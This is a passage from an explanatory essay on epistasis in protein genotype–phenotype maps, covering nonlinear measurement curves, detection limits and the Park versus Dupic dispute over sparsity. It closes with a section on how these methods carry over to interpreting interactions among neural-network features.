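| Pair effect | +200 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |

Taking logs removes the interaction from the true values. The instrument's limit happens to remove it from the raw readings, but creates a negative interaction in the logs of those readings.

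With more mutations, a nonlinear scale can produce interactions of every order. If 13 mutations each double the brightness, single effects explain all the variance on a log scale. On the raw scale, single effects explain 49% of the variance, pairs explain 33%, and triples and larger sets explain the remaining 18%.

Geneticists use the term global epistasis when a simple hidden score passes through a curve to give the measured trait. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) describes the usual assumption as a sparse hidden function followed by a curve that always rises or always falls.

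Noise also appears mostly at high orders, because it adds the same expected weight to every Fourier coefficient and nearly all coefficients have high order. With 13 mutations, 8,100 of the 8,192 coefficients have order 3 or more. If noise makes up 5% of the measured variance, almost all of that 5% will look like high-order epistasis.

If hidden effects add and the curve always rises, a mutation that helps in one variant can't harm another. Four of the five mutations in the antibiotic-resistance enzyme do switch between helping and harming, as do mutations in nearly half of the significant pairs in the fluorescent protein. Reversals larger than the measurement error are therefore good evidence of interactions that don't come from the curve.

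A reversal in the sign of a pair's interaction is weaker evidence. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports one in a protein with four variable sites. Mutations at sites 41 and 54 did better together than their separate effects predicted when site 39 held the amino acid isoleucine, and worse when it held tyrosine or tryptophan. This may be a genuine three-way interaction, but an S-shaped curve, which bends upwards at the bottom and downwards at the top, could produce the same reversal.

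*Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* tests whether high-order terms disappear after correcting for both curvature and noise. Terms of order 3 and above still accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average, and for 31% in one map. These maps may not be typical, since biologists measured and published them because they were interesting. In *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape*, Otwinowski and Nemenman (2013) found no evidence of third-order terms in a 75-letter stretch of bacterial DNA that controls a gene. Single changes accounted for about two thirds of the explainable variance and pairs for 7%.

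### The dispute over simple proteins

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that earlier studies made proteins look too complicated. They reanalysed 20 datasets with 32 to 160,000 possible variants each. Their method measures each effect from the average of all variants instead of from one natural protein. At the same time, it fits an S-shaped curve with a lower and an upper limit. These are the median R² values on variants left out of the fit:

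| Terms included | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Singles and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A model with single effects, pairwise interactions and the curve had an R² of at least 0.92 in every dataset. In six datasets, no variant differed from its prediction by more than a fifth of the trait's range, and in the others at most 2% of variants did. In all but one dataset, 6 to 44 terms were enough to reach an R² of 0.9. The exception was a protein whose sites the experimenters had chosen because they interact. When Park and colleagues instead calculated effects relative to one reference protein, the median R² for more heavily mutated variants was below 0.2.

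Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced several of the datasets, objected in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* that this last comparison was unfair. Most of the original studies had used regression on all the data, which averages out noise, rather than subtracting individual measurements from a reference. A regression on terms up to order k gives the same predictions in either expansion, because replacing each 0/1 variable with a ±1 variable never raises the order. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much variance the low orders explain, apart from the effect of the curve.

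They disagree about what that number means. Dupic and colleagues point to an antibody with 16 mutations, where a model with terms up to order 5 did best in cross-validation. Some order-5 effects were as large as 0.5, and they put the measurement error at about 0.005. They argue that high-order epistasis can be widespread and important while adding little to R².

In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024), Park and colleagues answered that this combination is an artefact. Suppose a protein works only when two mutations are both present, so its four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Measured from the original protein, neither mutation has an effect alone, and all the variance comes from the pair. Yet a regression on single effects gives each mutation an effect of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.67, so it attributes two-thirds of that variance to single mutations. Fitting the complete model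 then inflates the high-order terms by adding up noise. In a simulation with no fifth-order effects, this procedure produced fifth-order effects larger than all the others.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain the antibody result, because each order-5 estimate there averages over 2,048 backgrounds. The difference in scale explains more. An order-5 effect of 0.5 measured from a reference corresponds to a Fourier coefficient of 0.5/32, which has a weight of 0.00024. A few dozen such effects would add about 0.01 to the variance, which is easy to miss in R². But 16 mutations contain 4,368 sets of five, and if every set had an effect of 0.5, together they would add more than 1. So R² can stay nearly the same when a few high-order effects are large, but not when all of them are.

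The AND of three mutations illustrates the same point. Measured from the protein without them, it is purely a three-way effect. In the Fourier expansion, single mutations explain 43% of its variance, pairs another 43% and the triple only 14%. The low-order Fourier terms can therefore be enough to predict a randomly chosen variant, but following evolution from a particular ancestor requires the effects measured from that ancestor.

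### Detection limits or real interactions

The other disagreement was about the curve. Dupic and colleagues note that many of the datasets report binding energies, which should already add up without a curve, so fitting one could hide real interactions. They simulated 12 mutations with four pair interactions and no curve, and a fit using only single effects still made the data look curved. In their own antibody data, adding a curve changed the best-fitting order by at most one.

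Park and colleagues reply that these energies are calculated from assays rather than measured directly, and that every assay they know of has detection limits. The curve improved the fit in 17 of the 20 datasets, and it helped most where many variants lay at a limit. When they simulated data with a curve and only third-order effects, their method correctly attributed nothing to single effects or pairs.

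The most extreme dataset records how well variants of the same 16-mutation antibody bind to an influenza B protein. Only 81 of the 65,536 variants, about 0.1%, bind detectably. The curve raises the R² of single effects from 0.01 to 0.97, but both figures depend on these very few measurements.

Dupic and colleagues think such data often reflect strong high-order epistasis, in which several mutations do nothing alone but together allow binding. Park and colleagues think each mutation helps a little and the assay registers the total only above some limit. In their model for another influenza strain, about 36% of the antibody is bound when three key sites have the right amino acids, and changing any one of the three reduces this to below 1%. The measurements therefore resemble an AND, even though the hidden score is a plain sum of the mutations' effects.

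These are the score and the decision from the earlier section, except that the biologist can see only the decision. A more sensitive assay could help distinguish between the two accounts. If the effects add, variants that now look identical should differ by predictable amounts. If the mutations work only together, most of those variants should still look identical.

Detection limits also affect how many variants a laboratory must measure. For the influenza B dataset, ten single effects give an R² of 0.9, but finding them takes more than 16,000 random variants. For an antibody dataset of the same size, with almost no variants at a detection limit, 99 random variants are enough.

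### Larger sets of mutations

In *The genetic architecture of protein stability* (2024), Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues sampled variants from sets of more than 10¹⁰ combinations, too many to measure completely. Their models describe how mutations change folding energy, then use a curve to relate that energy to the measured trait. They found that the rules are simple for at least some proteins. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Simplified Rules for Predicting Protein Behavior* (2024), the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't captured interactions among three or more mutations, which could matter in some proteins.

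Interactions between mutations in different genes can also be sparse. The review *Epistasis and evolution* cites work on such mutations by Bakerlee and colleagues, in which relatively few terms again explained most of the variation.

All of these studies change only a small part of a protein. Park and colleagues suggest that this may hide high-order interactions, because the unchanged part keeps the protein in roughly the same shape. Mutations that refold the protein could alter many pair interactions at once. A newer study in *Science* randomises whole cores and surfaces of proteins. According to its abstract, quoted in the forum thread *Recent advances in the study of the protein universe and its evolution*, biologists have tested extremely few alternative cores or surfaces for any protein.

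### What carries over to networks

When a team can't read a network's score directly, it can fit the curve and the interactions together, as geneticists do. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai's method avoids estimating the curve. It learns by comparing which of two variants has the higher value, and a rising curve doesn't change that order.

The dispute over reference points also applies here. Averaging over all backgrounds suits questions about random masks. But a user's prompt, or a context in which nearly all features are off, is a particular starting point, like an ancestral protein. For small changes from such a starting point, effects measured from it are more relevant, even if they need a longer list of interactions.

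Networks are also much easier to test. Poelwijk and colleagues had to synthesise DNA, grow bacteria and sort millions of cells to test 8,192 settings. A team can run a small network on millions of settings, repeat any of them and choose the next ones based on the results. Goldreich–Levin and SPEX depend on being able to choose settings, while most of the genetic studies fit a model to whatever variants they have.

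The evidence for sparsity applies less well to neural networks. Atoms in a protein mostly act on their neighbours, which limits the combinations that can matter and lets Brookes and colleagues predict them from the structure. A network's features have no such distances between them, and any two in the same layer may feed the same later computation. Even a network trained on proteins needn't be as sparse as the proteins, as Tsui and Aghazadeh's results for ESM2 suggest. But training can encourage sparsity. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* describes a penalty on interactions that helps networks learn from few measured variants.

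Evolution may favour short lists for another reason. Poelwijk and colleagues suggest that proteins are easier to evolve if each mutation along the way leaves them working, which would rule out many patterns of interaction. Training may have a similar bias, since networks learn staircases of interactions more easily than isolated ones. But a network doesn't have to work well throughout training, so the constraint is weaker.

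The genetic results also come from functions with few inputs. The largest complete landscapes with two states per site cover 16 mutations. From the trend in their 20 datasets, Park and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 terms would give an R² of 0.9 for 100 sites with two states each. That is a tiny share of the roughly 10³⁰ possible terms, but more than a person could read. No experiment has tested the trend at that size.
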